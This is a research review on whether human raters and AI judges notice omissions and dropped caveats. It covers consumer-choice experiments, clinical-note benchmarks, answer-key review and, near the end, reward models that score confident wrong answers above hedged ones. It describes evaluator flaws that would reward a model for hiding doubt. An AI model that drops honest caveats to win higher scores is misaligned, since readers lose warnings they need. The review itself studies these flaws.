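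Students who saw only car A rated it 1.29 on average, while those who also saw car B rated it 0.66. When listing important features, students who saw only car A named 1.53 of its three features, compared with 0.88 for every three features it lacked. Those who saw both cars named almost equal numbers, 1.30 and 1.31. The difference in ratings was no longer reliable once the researchers adjusted for how important each student thought car A's features were. They concluded that car B had lowered car A's rating by reminding people of everything else a car needs.

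That may be right, but car B also had twice as many selling points, so the other car may have looked worse partly by comparison, as Sanbonmatsu and colleagues acknowledge. If car B had exposed a gap, students should also have felt less sure of their ratings and less satisfied with the information they had. Both measures moved in that direction, but neither change was reliable, so they don't settle the matter.

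### Lists that hide what they leave out

The third experiment borrowed its design from research on fault trees, which are branching lists of the ways a system can fail. In 1978 Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein asked people to imagine 100 occasions when a car wouldn't start and estimate how many each cause would account for. One version of the list had six causes, such as a weak battery or a faulty fuel system, plus a seventh category for all other problems. A pruned version left out three causes but kept the catch-all category.

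Suppose people with the full list assign 40 failures to three particular causes and 10 to "all other problems." If a pruned list drops those three causes, people who see it should assign 50 to "all other problems," because the dropped causes still stop cars from starting. In the experiment, people with the pruned list assigned too few failures to that category and more to the causes they could still see.

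Sanbonmatsu and colleagues had 98 business students read about three good features of a car. Before rating the car, the students divided 100% among the items on either a short or a long list, according to how important each item was in judging cars. The short list had the three features they had read about and a line for all other attributes. The long list added six more features.

| | Short list | Long list |
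|---|---|---|
| Importance given to the three described features | 80.8% | 34.7% |
| Average rating of the car (−4 to +4) | 1.65 | 0.31 |
| Was the information sufficient? (0 to 9) | 3.90 | 3.12 |

Both groups were explicitly invited to consider features that the description left out. The invitation had little effect on those with the short list, who gave everything else about a car (apart from the price, which they had to ignore) less than a fifth of the importance. Naming six absent features had a large effect. A marking form that ends with "any other omissions?" offers graders the same kind of catch-all and may have just as little effect.

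No group in this experiment rated the car without a list, so the long list may have lowered ratings, the short list may have raised them, or both. Students in the second experiment who read a three-feature description with no list averaged 1.29 on the same scales. This is closer to the short-list rating, which suggests that the long list lowered ratings more than the short list raised them, though the two experiments used different students. The evidence for the proposed mechanism is weaker than the evidence that the lists affected ratings. Among students with the same list, those who gave the described features more weight tended to rate the car higher, but the relationship was not statistically reliable (p = 0.11).

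A good mood may make people more likely to notice gaps. In *The influence of positive affect on sensitivity to important omissions* (2022), 39 students gave word associations either to cheerful words such as "joy" and "kittens" or to neutral ones such as "pencil", then read an advertisement listing four good features of a pen. The cheerful group was 1.2 points less keen to buy the pen on a seven-point scale. They also rated four features that the advertisement hadn't mentioned 0.8 points lower, but rated the advertised ones about the same. A later experiment added a complete description, and the effect appeared only when important information was missing, which makes it less likely that cheerful people are just less interested in shopping. But the evidence comes from one team, with 476 people across four experiments, and other research on mood gives reasons to expect the opposite.

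### Gaps count against the option that is already behind

Noticing a gap doesn't determine how a rater responds to it. Slovic and MacPhillamy had found that people give extra weight to dimensions that the options share. In *The Effects of Incomplete Information on Consumer Choice*, Kivetz and Simonson (2000) tested how far this extra weight could distort choices, in studies with about 3,000 people at an airport and a science museum. One set of options was three portable computers, each with one fact missing. The version below uses some of their values.

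| Computer | Memory | Battery life | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 16 MB | 8 hours | not given |
| B | not given | 3 hours | 166 MHz |
| C | more than A | not given | slower than B |

The descriptions of any two of these computers have only one attribute in common. A beats B on battery life, B beats C on speed, and C beats A on memory. Someone who decides by the shared attribute will prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, which is inconsistent with any ranking of the three. Of 94 people who made all three choices, 28% made these circular choices, and only one person chose the reverse in all three. The corresponding figures were 14% and none for yogurts, and 12% and under 1% for cordless phones. When different people made each choice between computers, so that nobody could try to be consistent, the majority preferences still formed a circle: A won 62% of the choices against B, B won 64% against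 C, and C won 79% against A.

These people knew that information was missing. The descriptions marked most of the gaps, and in a memory test people correctly recalled which values were missing 97% of the time. They also don't seem to have filled the gaps with average values. When Kivetz and Simonson printed middling values in the gaps, the circle of preferences reversed, because the option that was better on the shared attribute was now worse on the other two.

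People held a missing value against an option more often when its rival was better on the attribute they shared. In one study, 115 museum visitors wrote down the reasons for their choices, including choices between health clubs with some facts missing. One person didn't mind that a club's driving time was missing: "Usually driving time is not a problem for me." Another thought the same gap was serious: "Too far and I wouldn't get there regardless of cost." Across all the products, people cited a missing value as a reason against an option in 20% of cases when the option was behind on the shared attribute, and in 10% when it was ahead. When 64 airport travellers thought aloud while choosing, the figures were 42% and 28%. Only the rival changed in each comparison, while the option and its gap stayed the same.

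Kivetz and Simonson suggest that people form a tentative preference from the shared attribute and then interpret the gaps to support it. They note that it is hard to tell whether people do this before deciding or afterwards, to justify the decision. Either way, a grader's written complaint about an omission is weak evidence that the omission lowered the score. The grader may have disliked the report for other reasons and then used the gap to support that judgment.

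Car B may have reminded students of what car A's description left out, but comparing two options also leads people to give too much weight to the attributes that both descriptions cover. This may even make the decision feel easier. On a difficulty scale from 0 to 10, people rated choices that followed the shared attribute at 3.4 and choices that went against it at 4.1.

This bias is also hard to reduce. Slovic and MacPhillamy had warned people about it, corrected them after each judgment and paid them to weigh the dimensions equally, but none of this reduced it. Kivetz and Simonson had 150 people rate the importance of each attribute before choosing. The share who chose computer B over C fell from 64% to 43%, so the majority choices no longer formed a circle. For yogurts, one of the three preferences weakened, but the estimated rate of circular preferences barely changed, from 29% to 28%.

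Thinking about criteria in advance worked much better in the car experiment, probably because students learned from the long list about features they hadn't thought of. Kivetz and Simonson's participants could already see all three attributes and where the gaps were. A list of criteria can help a rater notice that something is missing, but the rater may still excuse the gap in one option and hold it against another.

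### When people guess well

Jekel and colleagues tested how closely people's guesses about missing facts match the odds. Participants judged which of two stocks was more profitable, using several experts' recommendations for or against each. A question mark replaced one of the opinions.

The experts' habits determined which opinion that question mark most likely replaced. In one condition, each expert recommended one stock and rejected the other in 90 out of 100 pairs, and recommended both in the remaining 10. Of the 110 recommendations this produced, 90 were paired with a rejection. So if an expert recommended one stock and the opinion on the other was missing, the missing opinion had an 82% chance (90/110) of being a rejection. In another condition, each expert recommended only one stock in 55 pairs and both in 45, so an opinion missing next to a recommendation had a 62% chance (90/145)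 of being another recommendation. If the visible opinion was a recommendation, assuming that the missing one was a rejection would therefore usually be right in the first condition and usually wrong in the second. The same assumption would always be wrong if the visible opinion was a rejection, because the experts never rejected both stocks.

In the first experiment, 60 people learned these rates from the instructions. In some choices, they would pick one stock if they assumed that the expert was generally favourable, and the other if they assumed that the expert usually split. People went with the expert's general favourability in 54% of these choices when that was the better guide, and in 31% when splitting was, so they adapted, but far from completely. Between 26% and 30% of participants in these two conditions chose as if any missing opinion was a rejection.

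That pessimism almost vanished in the next two experiments, with 64 and 50 people, where participants learned the rates from 200 practice rounds that revealed each missing opinion afterwards. Feedback may therefore reduce a blanket penalty more than stating the odds does, but graders seldom get this kind of feedback because they rarely learn what a missing paragraph would have contained. Participants could also earn a bonus for guessing the missing opinions correctly, and Jekel and colleagues caution that this may have made them more attentive to gaps. Question marks already showed participants where the gaps were, so the experiments didn't test whether people would notice them unaided.

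Jekel and colleagues built on work by Rocio Garcia-Retamero and Jörg Rieskamp, who proposed that people adjust to why information is missing. If bad news is missing more often than good news, assuming the worst is the accurate policy, and Garcia-Retamero and Rieskamp found that people assume the worst more often in that situation. Otherwise, people tend to use other assumptions, such as the average of what they have seen.

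This fits a pattern Jekel and colleagues see in earlier research. People tend to assume the worst when someone seems to have withheld a fact on purpose, as in a job interview or an advertisement. Their examples include Johnson and Levin's televisions, whose ratings may have fallen partly because people suspected the seller. But suspicion can't fully explain how people treat product descriptions, since most people who rated the camera showed no sign of it.

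### The empty chair

In court, if a party fails to call a witness who might have been expected to help its case, the empty chair doctrine lets the opposing lawyer comment on the absence and lets the judge invite jurors to draw an adverse inference. In *Voices From an Empty Chair*, Webster, King and Kassin (1991) gave 50 mock jurors a trial transcript in which a defence witness didn't testify. They varied whether the witness was central or peripheral to the case, and whether the prosecutor suggested that the absence should count against the defence.

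The prosecutor's comment on the missing witness made jurors less favourable to the defence when the witness was central, but more favourable when the witness was peripheral, compared with jurors who didn't read it. Perhaps jurors thought that a prosecutor with a strong case wouldn't bother with a minor witness. The results measure the effect of pointing out an absence, which may be quite different from that of an absence nobody mentions. The size of either effect is also very uncertain, because the study spread 50 people over four versions of the trial.

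Jurors who notice an absence still have to work out what kind it is. *Evaluating Negative Forensic Evidence* separates negative evidence from missing evidence. Police have negative evidence if they test a suspect's hands for gunshot residue and find none, but the evidence is missing if they never run the test. Similarly, when a report doesn't mention side effects, its reader can't tell whether someone checked for them and found none or nobody checked.

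### People checking AI drafts

Studies of shoppers and mock jurors are less relevant to evaluating AI text than a 2025 study by Biro and colleagues, in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted patient messages containing planted errors. Fox and colleagues report that the physicians caught omissions about as often as objective errors, roughly a quarter to a third of each. By contrast, the AI judges in Fox and colleagues' own tests were much better at detecting added or altered content than omissions.

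The physicians missed most of the omissions in the draft messages, although the bicycle and camera experiments might suggest that their medical knowledge would help them notice what was missing. They also missed most of the errors, which were visible on the page, so the difficulty of seeing what isn't there can't be the only reason. They may have read quickly or trusted the drafts too much, and either habit would lead them to miss both omissions and errors.

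The similar catch rates don't establish that people in general detect omissions as easily as errors, because the rates depend on which faults the researchers plant. A missing warning about a dangerous drug is easier to spot than a slightly wrong date, and a different selection of faults could make either omissions or errors easier to catch. Fox and colleagues call the comparison with AI judges only indicative, because the tasks and texts differed.

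Reviewing a draft also differs from scoring one. A physician decides whether a message is fit to send, while a paid rater may have to choose the better of two answers on an unfamiliar subject. The rater has less knowledge on which to base criteria, and comparing the answers may expose a gap in one or draw attention to what both cover. We also can't infer from the physicians' results how much a noticed omission would lower a score.

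Other medical evidence suggests that omissions may be harder to catch than other errors. *For the record*, a review of software that drafts clinical notes from speech, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in speech recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%, but adds that reviewers may find omissions especially hard to spot.

A small audit shows how hard it is to test whether people notice a gap. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* examined 50 AI drafts and found six omissions and one fabrication, a record of a splint and dressing that nobody had applied. Of the six physicians who worked from that draft, all but the least experienced removed the fabrication. For the omissions, the researchers looked at notes the same physicians had written by hand, and 21 of the 36 relevant notes left out the same item as the AI.

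The researchers took this as a sign that the missing items weren't very important. That is plausible, but physicians also forget things that matter, as Fox and colleagues found when they checked clinicians' notes against transcripts. A note written from scratch also can't show whether its author would have noticed the gap in someone else's draft. In a fairer test, physicians would decide what a note must contain before seeing the draft, and researchers would then count how many of the missing items the physicians restore.

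## Do AI judges notice what an answer leaves out?

Unlike the physicians who reviewed AI-drafted messages, AI judges usually detect most false or added content but overlook most omissions. But some AI judges given a reference answer are stricter about small omissions than people are.

### Finding deleted lines

*AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models can spot missing text. Each model received a document and a copy with about a tenth of its lines deleted, and had to list the missing lines. The documents were poems, sequences of numbers, and code changes from GitHub. The models didn't have to decide which omissions mattered, and an ordinary file-comparison program could do the task perfectly.

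The score, called F1, rises when a model lists missing lines and falls when it lists lines that are still there. A perfect list scores 100. A model that copied out the whole original would include every missing line but score only about 18. The table shows some of the results.

| Model | Poems | Number sequences | Code changes | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning | 87.3 | 95.4 | 30.9 | 71.2 |
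| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with reasoning | 72.7 | 96.0 | 40.0 | 69.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 54.3 | 57.5 | 36.2 | 49.3 |
| GPT-4o | 38.4 | 48.1 | 39.4 | 42.0 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 4.9 | 21.9 | 17.3 | 14.7 |

The best models did well on number sequences. Many of these sequences rise or fall in equal steps, so a jump from 117 to 125 in a series that goes up by 4 shows that 121 is missing. No model scored above 40 on code changes.

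Fu and colleagues then reversed the task for three models by inserting lines from Harry Potter into the poems and code changes and asking the models to find them. The models scored about 99.5 on poems and at least 86.2 on code. Their scores were 56.9% lower on average when they had to find deletions instead. This comparison probably exaggerates the difference, because a sentence about Harry Potter is conspicuous in a computer program. A line added to a poem would be harder to find if it were by the same poet.

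Reasoning before answering raised scores by only 7.9% on average for the two models tested with and without it. It also used about 8,000 extra tokens (word fragments) per task, while the documents themselves averaged 2,700. Models did worse when fewer lines were missing, which is a bad sign for using them as judges to find a single gap in a report. The scoring may explain part of that result, because a few wrong guesses lower F1 more when fewer lines are missing.

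### The attention explanation

Fu and colleagues suspect that the difficulty comes from attention, the mechanism language models use to draw information from text. As a model processes a piece of text, it forms a query, compares it with a key for each piece of text it can draw on, and takes most of its information from the pieces whose keys match best. A deleted line has no keys in the edited copy, so the model can't attend to it there as it can to an inserted line.

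To test this idea, they put a marker in the copy wherever they had deleted a line, and scores rose by 35.7% on average. This improvement fits the attention explanation, but it also fits simpler ones. The markers show how many lines are missing and where, so the model only has to find the preceding line in the original and copy out the next one. They would be just as useful to a person comparing two long poems.

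Attention can't make it impossible for models to detect missing text, since two models scored above 95 on number sequences. A model can check whether each line of the original appears in the copy instead of searching the copy for gaps. Markers that show where text is missing wouldn't help a real judge, because anyone who could place them would already know what was missing.

The models in this test date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones would probably score higher. But judging is harder than this test, because a judge seldom has an intact copy for comparison and also has to decide whether the missing content matters.

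### Clinical notes with one fact removed

Fox and colleagues tested this harder task in 2026 with notes of medical consultations. They needed notes that were missing one known fact, but clinicians' own notes already had gaps. So they had a language model list the facts in each consultation transcript without seeing any note, and used further model checks to find trivial or unsupported items on the list. They then used the list to correct and complete an existing note, and made a flawed copy of the corrected version. In each copy they either removed one fact (such as a patient's allergy to an antibiotic), added one false statement, or altered one true statement.

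Removing a fact was difficult because clinical notes are repetitive, and almost a third of the facts in the clean notes appeared in more than one place. A panel of models rejected 55 of 126 attempts to remove every trace of a fact, mostly because part of the fact remained or the note no longer read naturally. Fox and colleagues therefore also built pairs in which they deliberately left a fragment or a full restatement of the fact.

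The finished benchmark has 500 pairs, of which 298 contain an omission and 202 contain a commission. The researchers excluded five of the omission pairs from the main test because those pairs came from consultations they had used during development.

All the judges in the main test used the same GPT model, which read both the transcript and the note. Fox and colleagues tested eight designs, covering every combination of three choices. The judge either checked only whether the transcript supported everything in the note, or also checked whether anything important was missing. It gave either a yes/no verdict or a score from 0 to 10, and it answered either once or eight times with the answers combined.

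| What the judge checks | Answer | Times asked | Paired discrimination, commissions | Paired discrimination, omissions | Notes with an omission flagged | Clean notes flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support only | yes/no | 1 | 0.875 | 0.500 | 9.6% | 8.9% |
| Support only | yes/no | 8 | 0.904 | 0.509 | 9.6% | 7.4% |
| Support only | score | 1 | 0.911 | 0.549 | 1.0% | 1.5% |
| Support only | score | 8 | 0.944 | 0.582 | 2.4% | 2.1% |
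| Support and completeness | yes/no | 1 | 0.792 | 0.539 | 40.3% | 31.8% |
| Support and completeness | yes/no | 8 | 0.869 | 0.591 | 42.3% | 32.1% |
| Support and completeness | score | 1 | 0.895 | 0.585 | 4.7% | 5.7% |
| Support and completeness | score | 8 | 0.939 | 0.634 | 8.3% | 6.5% |

Across the eight judge designs, paired discrimination ranged from 0.79 to 0.94 for errors of commission and from 0.50 to 0.63 for errors of omission, where 0.5 is chance. The four support-only designs exaggerate this gap because their judges weren't asked to look for missing facts. The judges in the other four were asked to, but still reached only 0.54 to 0.63 on omissions.

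When the judge checked completeness and gave each note a single score, the two notes in an omission pair tied 63% of the time, and the note with the omission scored lower in only 27% of pairs.

The best design did somewhat better when the missing fact was critical (0.68) than when it was peripheral (0.57). It also did better when the fact was entirely absent from the note (0.69) than when it was fully restated elsewhere in the note (0.53). Passing the restated cases may be reasonable, since a careful reader can still find the fact. But those cases don't explain the overall result, because even 0.69 is far below the same judge's score on commissions.

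### Scoring one note at a time

Paired discrimination is an easier test than ordinary use, because it compares each flawed note with an otherwise identical note about the same patient. In ordinary use, the judge sees a single note and has to decide whether to flag it. Suppose a judge scores a clean note about a sore throat 9.2 and its flawed twin 9.0, and scores a clean note about chest pain 8.6 and its flawed twin 8.4. Its paired discrimination is perfect, because it ordered both pairs correctly. But any cut-off that flags the flawed sore-throat note at 9.0 also flags the clean chest-pain note at 8.6, because one missing fact changes the score less than the ordinary differences between notes do.

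The last two columns of the table show how the eight designs did on single notes. A detection rate means little without the false-alarm rate, the share of sound outputs that the judge wrongly flags. The judges that gave yes/no verdicts on completeness flagged 40% to 42% of the notes with an omission, but they also flagged 32% of the clean notes. Once Fox and colleagues combined the repeated runs, a gap of that size could easily have been due to chance. The judges that gave scores rarely flagged anything, and the best of them caught 8.3% of the omissions with a false-alarm rate of 6.5%.

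Moving the cut-off doesn't solve the problem. AUC, which doesn't depend on a cut-off, is the probability that a randomly chosen flawed note scores worse than a randomly chosen clean one. For omissions, it was between 0.50, which is chance level, and 0.58 across the eight designs. The best design reached 0.81 on a separate set of clinical texts with errors that physicians had labelled, and caught 51% of those errors with a false-alarm rate of 10%. So the same judge can pick out a flawed text on its own when the flaw is a wrong statement.

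It also did better on real notes than on the constructed ones. Fox and colleagues ran it on 261 notes by commercial AI scribes, and it flagged 30% of the 87 notes with a confirmed omission and 10% of the 174 notes in which a checking panel had confirmed no fault. Some of its flags may have been for other faults, but real notes also tend to lack several facts at once, which gives a judge more chances to notice something. The benchmark may therefore understate how often a judge flags a badly incomplete note, even if the benchmark is right about notes missing a single fact.

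### How far the clinical result reaches

The judges in the main test answered without reasoning first, which Fox and colleagues chose to reflect the cost and speed limits of everyday evaluation. On a subset of 151 pairs, letting the single-score completeness judge reason at length raised its performance on omissions from 0.57 to 0.67. Its performance on commissions also rose, so the gap between the two didn't shrink, although the subset had only 20 commission pairs.

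The choice of model also matters. Fox and colleagues reran two of the designs with a Gemini model, which scored 0.95 and 0.96 on commissions but 0.55 and 0.68 on omissions. In the better design, it also caught about 20% of omissions on single notes with a false-alarm rate below 4%, which none of the eight GPT designs came close to. But the Gemini model always reasons before it answers, so the improvement could come from the model, the reasoning or both. The finding that judges can't detect omissions in single notes therefore applies only to one GPT model with its reasoning turned off, while the difference between omissions and commissions also appears with Gemini.

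The lead author works for Composo, which sells evaluation tools and so stands to benefit from a result showing that ordinary judges fail. But Composo's own judge also did badly, scoring 0.52 on omissions, and the benchmark and the judges' answers on it are public.

A more serious concern is that the facts came from a model's list, and no outside clinician has confirmed that removing each one made the note deficient. A concise note can leave out much of a consultation, so the judge may have been right not to flag some of the omissions it appeared to miss. This explanation is less convincing for the facts graded critical, where the best design still scored only 0.68.

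### Missing entries in answer keys

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, found a similar pattern outside medicine. They had models review the answer keys to 240 vocabulary questions that each asked for every word that can have a given meaning. The correct keys came from WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning. A reviewer saw either the correct key, one with two wrong words added, or one with two correct words missing, and could propose words to remove or add. The reviewers in the table are three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 model.

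| Reviewer | Planted wrong words caught | Missing words restored | Words added per correct key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 71% | 10% | 1.1 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 86% | 15% | 1.2 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 86% | 38% | 5.5 |

The two smaller models identified 71% to 86% of the extra words and restored 10% to 15% of the missing ones. The largest model restored more, but it also proposed more than five additions to keys that needed none. Some of those additions may have been good answers, because WordNet leaves out some synonyms.

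Chen and colleagues removed that uncertainty with a second test. The reviewer saw a list of 15 words and a simple rule, such as "contains a double letter", so the correct key was beyond dispute. The reviewer was GPT-5.1, a much stronger model, and it caught 94% of the planted wrong words and restored 64% of the missing words. But it also proposed removing words from 64% of the correct keys and adding words to 54% of them, so the detection rates alone don't show a large improvement.

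Chen and colleagues subtract these false alarms from the detection rates, which leaves 30 points for extra words and 9 for missing ones. The 9 points could be due to chance. The subtraction is rough because a detection counts only if the reviewer names the right word, while any unneeded edit counts as a false alarm. The adjusted figures are therefore better evidence of which fault was easier to catch than of how much easier it was.

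Chen and colleagues explain the difference without mentioning attention. A reviewer can test a wrong word because it is on the page, but has to think of a missing word before testing it, and thinking of all the right words amounts to writing the key. Even a reviewer that judged every word perfectly would have to go through all the candidates to be sure a key was complete. The same is true of people, so this explanation doesn't depend on how language models are built.

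This explanation fits the vocabulary keys well, but it can't fully explain the 15-word test, where the reviewer could see every candidate word. GPT-5.1 only had to check each word against the rule and then against the key, which it can probably do when it has room to reason. In a related test where it had to write the keys itself, a small reasoning allowance raised its F1 score from 0.67 to 0.98, where 1 is perfect. A reviewer that reasons may therefore catch many more omissions when a clear rule defines what belongs.

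### Omissions that nobody planted

Researchers who deliberately leave information out of answers know exactly what is missing, but their omissions may not resemble the ones that occur naturally. In *Same Verdict, Different Reasons*, DeLucia, Huang and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by using medical chatbot answers that clinicians had rated for completeness. They tested three language models as judges on two sets of answers, using rubrics at three levels of detail.

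The AI judges' AUC for telling incomplete answers from complete ones was between 0.49 and 0.66, so at worst they did no better than chance. A hospital that wanted to catch 90% of the incomplete answers would have to send more than 90% of all answers to clinicians, so using the judges would save almost no work. More detailed rubrics and worked examples made the judges stricter or more lenient but no better at identifying incomplete answers. Extra medical training didn't help either. The best result came from GPT-5 Mini with an analytical rubric.

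Even when a judge and a clinician both called an answer incomplete, they named the same main omission only 24.6% of the time and raised entirely different concerns 30.2% of the time. Clinicians don't always agree with one another about what matters most, so a mismatch doesn't necessarily mean the judge was wrong. Still, a judge that correctly calls an answer incomplete may lead the answer's author to fix the wrong problem.

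These results come from a different research group and task, so Fox and colleagues' findings are less likely to be a product of how they built their notes. Both studies, like Chen and colleagues' work, predate the strongest models of late 2026, so the size of the problem in the newest judges is uncertain.

### Judges that are too strict

The judges in these studies mostly had to work out for themselves what was missing. Many automated evaluations instead give the judge a reference answer, and the complaint is then often that the judge is too strict about omissions. Xie, Gwizdz and Feng (2025), in *Prompting a Weighting Mechanism into LLM-as-a-Judge in Two-Step*, start from the observation that such judges have little tolerance for minor omissions. For example, when a user asks how a software feature works, the judge may reject a good answer because it leaves out the release date.

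Xie and colleagues sorted facts into critical, supporting and trivial, and told the judge to ignore trivial omissions. On 192 questions about the software company Databricks' products, judges with these instructions agreed with people 88.5% to 95.8% of the time, compared with 85.9% for the original judge. This is the improvement one would expect if the original judge was too strict. But most of the new judges were also different models from the original, and they were re-evaluating answers in a second step, so the instructions may explain only part of the improvement. The researchers didn't separately count how often the original judge had penalized a trivial omission.

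Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, came across the same behaviour while studying deception. He gave GPT-4.1 Mini the true facts of each scenario and had it rate how far answers deceived a user by leaving things out. On 120 answers that he also rated by hand, he and the judge agreed 82% of the time on whether there was a deceptive omission. Some of the disagreements, though he doesn't say how many, arose because the judge marked an answer down for not containing every detail, even though the user had everything needed.

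The clearest numbers come from *Beyond Case Law* (Chae, Yeom and colleagues, 2026), in which GPT-4o and people graded the same answers to questions about Korean fire-safety law by comparing them with the official replies.

| | People accepted the answer | People rejected the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Judge accepted it | 61.2% | 0.9% |
| Judge rejected it | 10.8% | 27.1% |

The AI judge rejected 15% of the answers that people accepted, and accepted only 3% of those that people rejected. It was the stricter grader, but omissions may not be the main reason. Chae and colleagues first suggest that it rejected accurate answers for having too little detail. But after looking more closely at individual cases, they mostly attribute the rejections to answers giving more detail than a brief official reply. In either case, the judge seems to have required a good answer to match the official reply.

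Even with the reference, the judge sometimes missed omissions. Chae and colleagues report that the few answers it wrongly accepted included generic ones that lacked a necessary detail, such as the name of the responsible ministry. People marked those answers down.

### What a list changes

The two sets of findings would be consistent if judges overlook missing information when nothing names it and penalize it too heavily when a list does. The first half has good support. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) describes a judge that passed a fluent answer that cautiously declined to guess, then flagged the same answer when it could also see three source passages. Even a judge that cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest one in the study didn't make up for a missing source.

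A source alone isn't enough, though, since Fox and colleagues' judges had the whole transcript and still missed most omissions. The missing fact is in the transcript, but nothing there marks it as something the note needs. Fox and colleagues also tested judges that turned the transcript into a list of items and checked the note against each one, which tests both halves of the idea fairly directly.

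| What the judge works from | Paired discrimination, omissions | Notes with an omission flagged | Clean notes flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| A general instruction to check completeness (best of the eight designs) | 0.63 | 8.3% | 6.5% |
| A checklist of about 25 items | 0.65 | 67.7% | 50.9% |
| A list of about 62 facts | 0.81 | 99.0% | 98.7% |

The judge with the longest list was much better at scoring the flawed note below its twin, but it also flagged almost every clean note. This was because it flagged any note that didn't fully cover all 62 facts, and clinicians sensibly leave out some of what is said in a consultation. Its excessive strictness therefore came as much from the rule for using the list as from the list itself. Xie and colleagues' instruction to ignore trivial facts addresses the same problem.

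Naming the missing item also seems to help less if the judge can still give one overall score. When Fox and colleagues listed facts in the judge's instructions but still asked for a single score, paired discrimination on omissions rose only from 0.57 to 0.63, in one run. Their more successful fixes have the judge check the facts one at a time. A judge given a reference answer usually isn't required to do this, which may be why Chae and colleagues' judge was sometimes too strict and at other times missed a necessary detail.

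A list of what an answer should include mainly helps a judge that checks each item separately. Whether that judge then becomes too strict depends on how much each missing item lowers the score. Using a list also raises the question of what happens when the list itself has gaps.

In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026) tested that with four more recent judges. Each judge had to decide whether an answer cited an internet technical standard that was still in force on a given date. It saw the titles, dates and summaries of the cited standard and a newer one, which were often enough to tell that the newer one had replaced the older one. In some versions of the test, it also saw an entry from a record of replacements. For 24 outdated citations, the researchers had deleted the replacement from the record, so the entry wrongly showed the old standard as in force.

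| Judge | Outdated citations caught from the texts alone | Caught with the incomplete record |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 of 24 | 1 of 24 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 of 24 | 9 of 24 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 of 24 | 9 of 24 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 of 24 | 0 of 24 |

Every judge did worse with the record than without it. When the entry was changed to say only that no replacement was recorded, which was true, the judges still missed problems they had caught without the record. They appear to have taken the lack of information in the record as evidence that nothing was wrong, much as the students with the short list of car features gave little weight to features that weren't on it. With a warning that the record was incomplete, every judge except Gemma caught most of these problems again, but the warning also led to some false alarms.

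The faults in this experiment were outdated citations, so the experiment doesn't directly show that an incomplete rubric makes judges miss omissions in an answer. But anyone who lets a model write the rubric or answer key runs that risk. In a working system with 43,227 scored items, Chen and colleagues found that model-written keys left out acceptable answers about ten times as often as they included wrong ones.

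## Do evaluators reward answers that drop caveats and doubt?

Authors can leave out their doubts as well as their facts. A hedge expresses general doubt without naming a specific limit. In the reading summary, "I'm not certain, but the programme seems to work" would be a hedge. A caveat states a particular limit, such as the remark that every trial lasted one term, so nobody knows whether the gain persists. Cutting either one hides how sure the author was, but cutting the caveat also removes information the head teacher could act on, perhaps by testing the pupils again a year later.

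Most experiments vary only hedges, probably because hedges are easier to add. A researcher can put "I'm not entirely sure, but" in front of thousands of answers without changing their factual content. A caveat has to be true of the particular case, so someone has to write and check each one. The evidence on hedges is therefore much better, and it may not apply to caveats.

### Right but unsure against wrong but sure

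Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, propose an ordering that any reward model capable of a task should follow:

r(correct) ≥ r(correct, hedged) ≥ r(wrong, hedged) ≥ r(wrong)

A reward model should score a right answer at least as high as a wrong one. It should favor the unhedged answer when both are right and the hedged answer when both are wrong, because the hedge at least warns the reader.

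Authors are often unsure whether they are right, and this ordering gives them a reason to say so. Suppose a plain right answer earns 10 points, a hedged right answer 8, a hedged wrong answer 3 and a plain wrong answer 0. Hedging then loses 2 points if the answer is right and gains 3 if it is wrong. If p is the chance of being right, hedging raises the expected score when 3(1 − p) > 2p, or p < 0.6. But if the evaluator scores a hedged wrong answer below a plain wrong one, hedging loses points whether the answer is right or wrong, so an author who wants the highest score should never admit doubt.

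Fein and colleagues tested five reward models on questions from four benchmarks, including school mathematics (GSM8K-MC) and academic subjects (MMLU). They phrased each answer both as "The answer is X" and as "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is X." The ranges in the table cover the four benchmarks.

| Reward model | Hedged wrong answer beats plain wrong answer | Hedged correct answer beats plain wrong answer | Average accuracy lost to a hedge on the correct answer |
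|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 27–39% | 32–46% | 9.4 points |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 2–10% | 24–32% | 30.6 points |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 3–24% | 47–63% | 23.1 points |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 6–63% | 35–78% | 22.6 points |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 1–10% | 27–67% | 27.1 points |

In 19 of the 20 combinations of reward model and benchmark, the model preferred a wrong answer without a hedge to the same answer with one. The exception was AllenAI-Llama-8B on PlausibleQA, a set of questions with tempting wrong options, where the hedged version won 63% of the time.

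Reward models' accuracy, the share of pairs in which they score the correct answer above the wrong one, fell by an average of 22.6 percentage points when only the correct answer carried a hedge. On school mathematics, Skywork-Llama-8B, which led a public ranking of reward models at the time, scored the unhedged wrong answer above the hedged correct one in nearly three-quarters of pairs. DeBERTa, an older model, lost the least accuracy, but it had little to lose because it scored the correct answer higher only about half the time even without hedges.

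The reward models lost accuracy on pairs that they had ranked correctly before the hedge was added. Treating a hedge as a warning sign might be reasonable when a model can't identify the right answer, but that doesn't justify the errors on these pairs. The models' preference for unhedged answers also hardly depended on whether they had ranked the original pair correctly. On MMLU, Skywork-Llama-8B preferred the unhedged version of a correct answer 99.7% of the time when it had ranked the unhedged answers correctly, and 98.6% when it had ranked them wrongly.

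The bias turned out to be easy to remove. Fein and colleagues recorded each reward model's activations, the internal numbers from which it computes a score, for hedged and plain versions of the same answers. Subtracting one average from the other gave a direction p, scaled to length 1, that represents hedging. They then took that direction out of the activations h for each new answer:

h′ = h − (p · h)p

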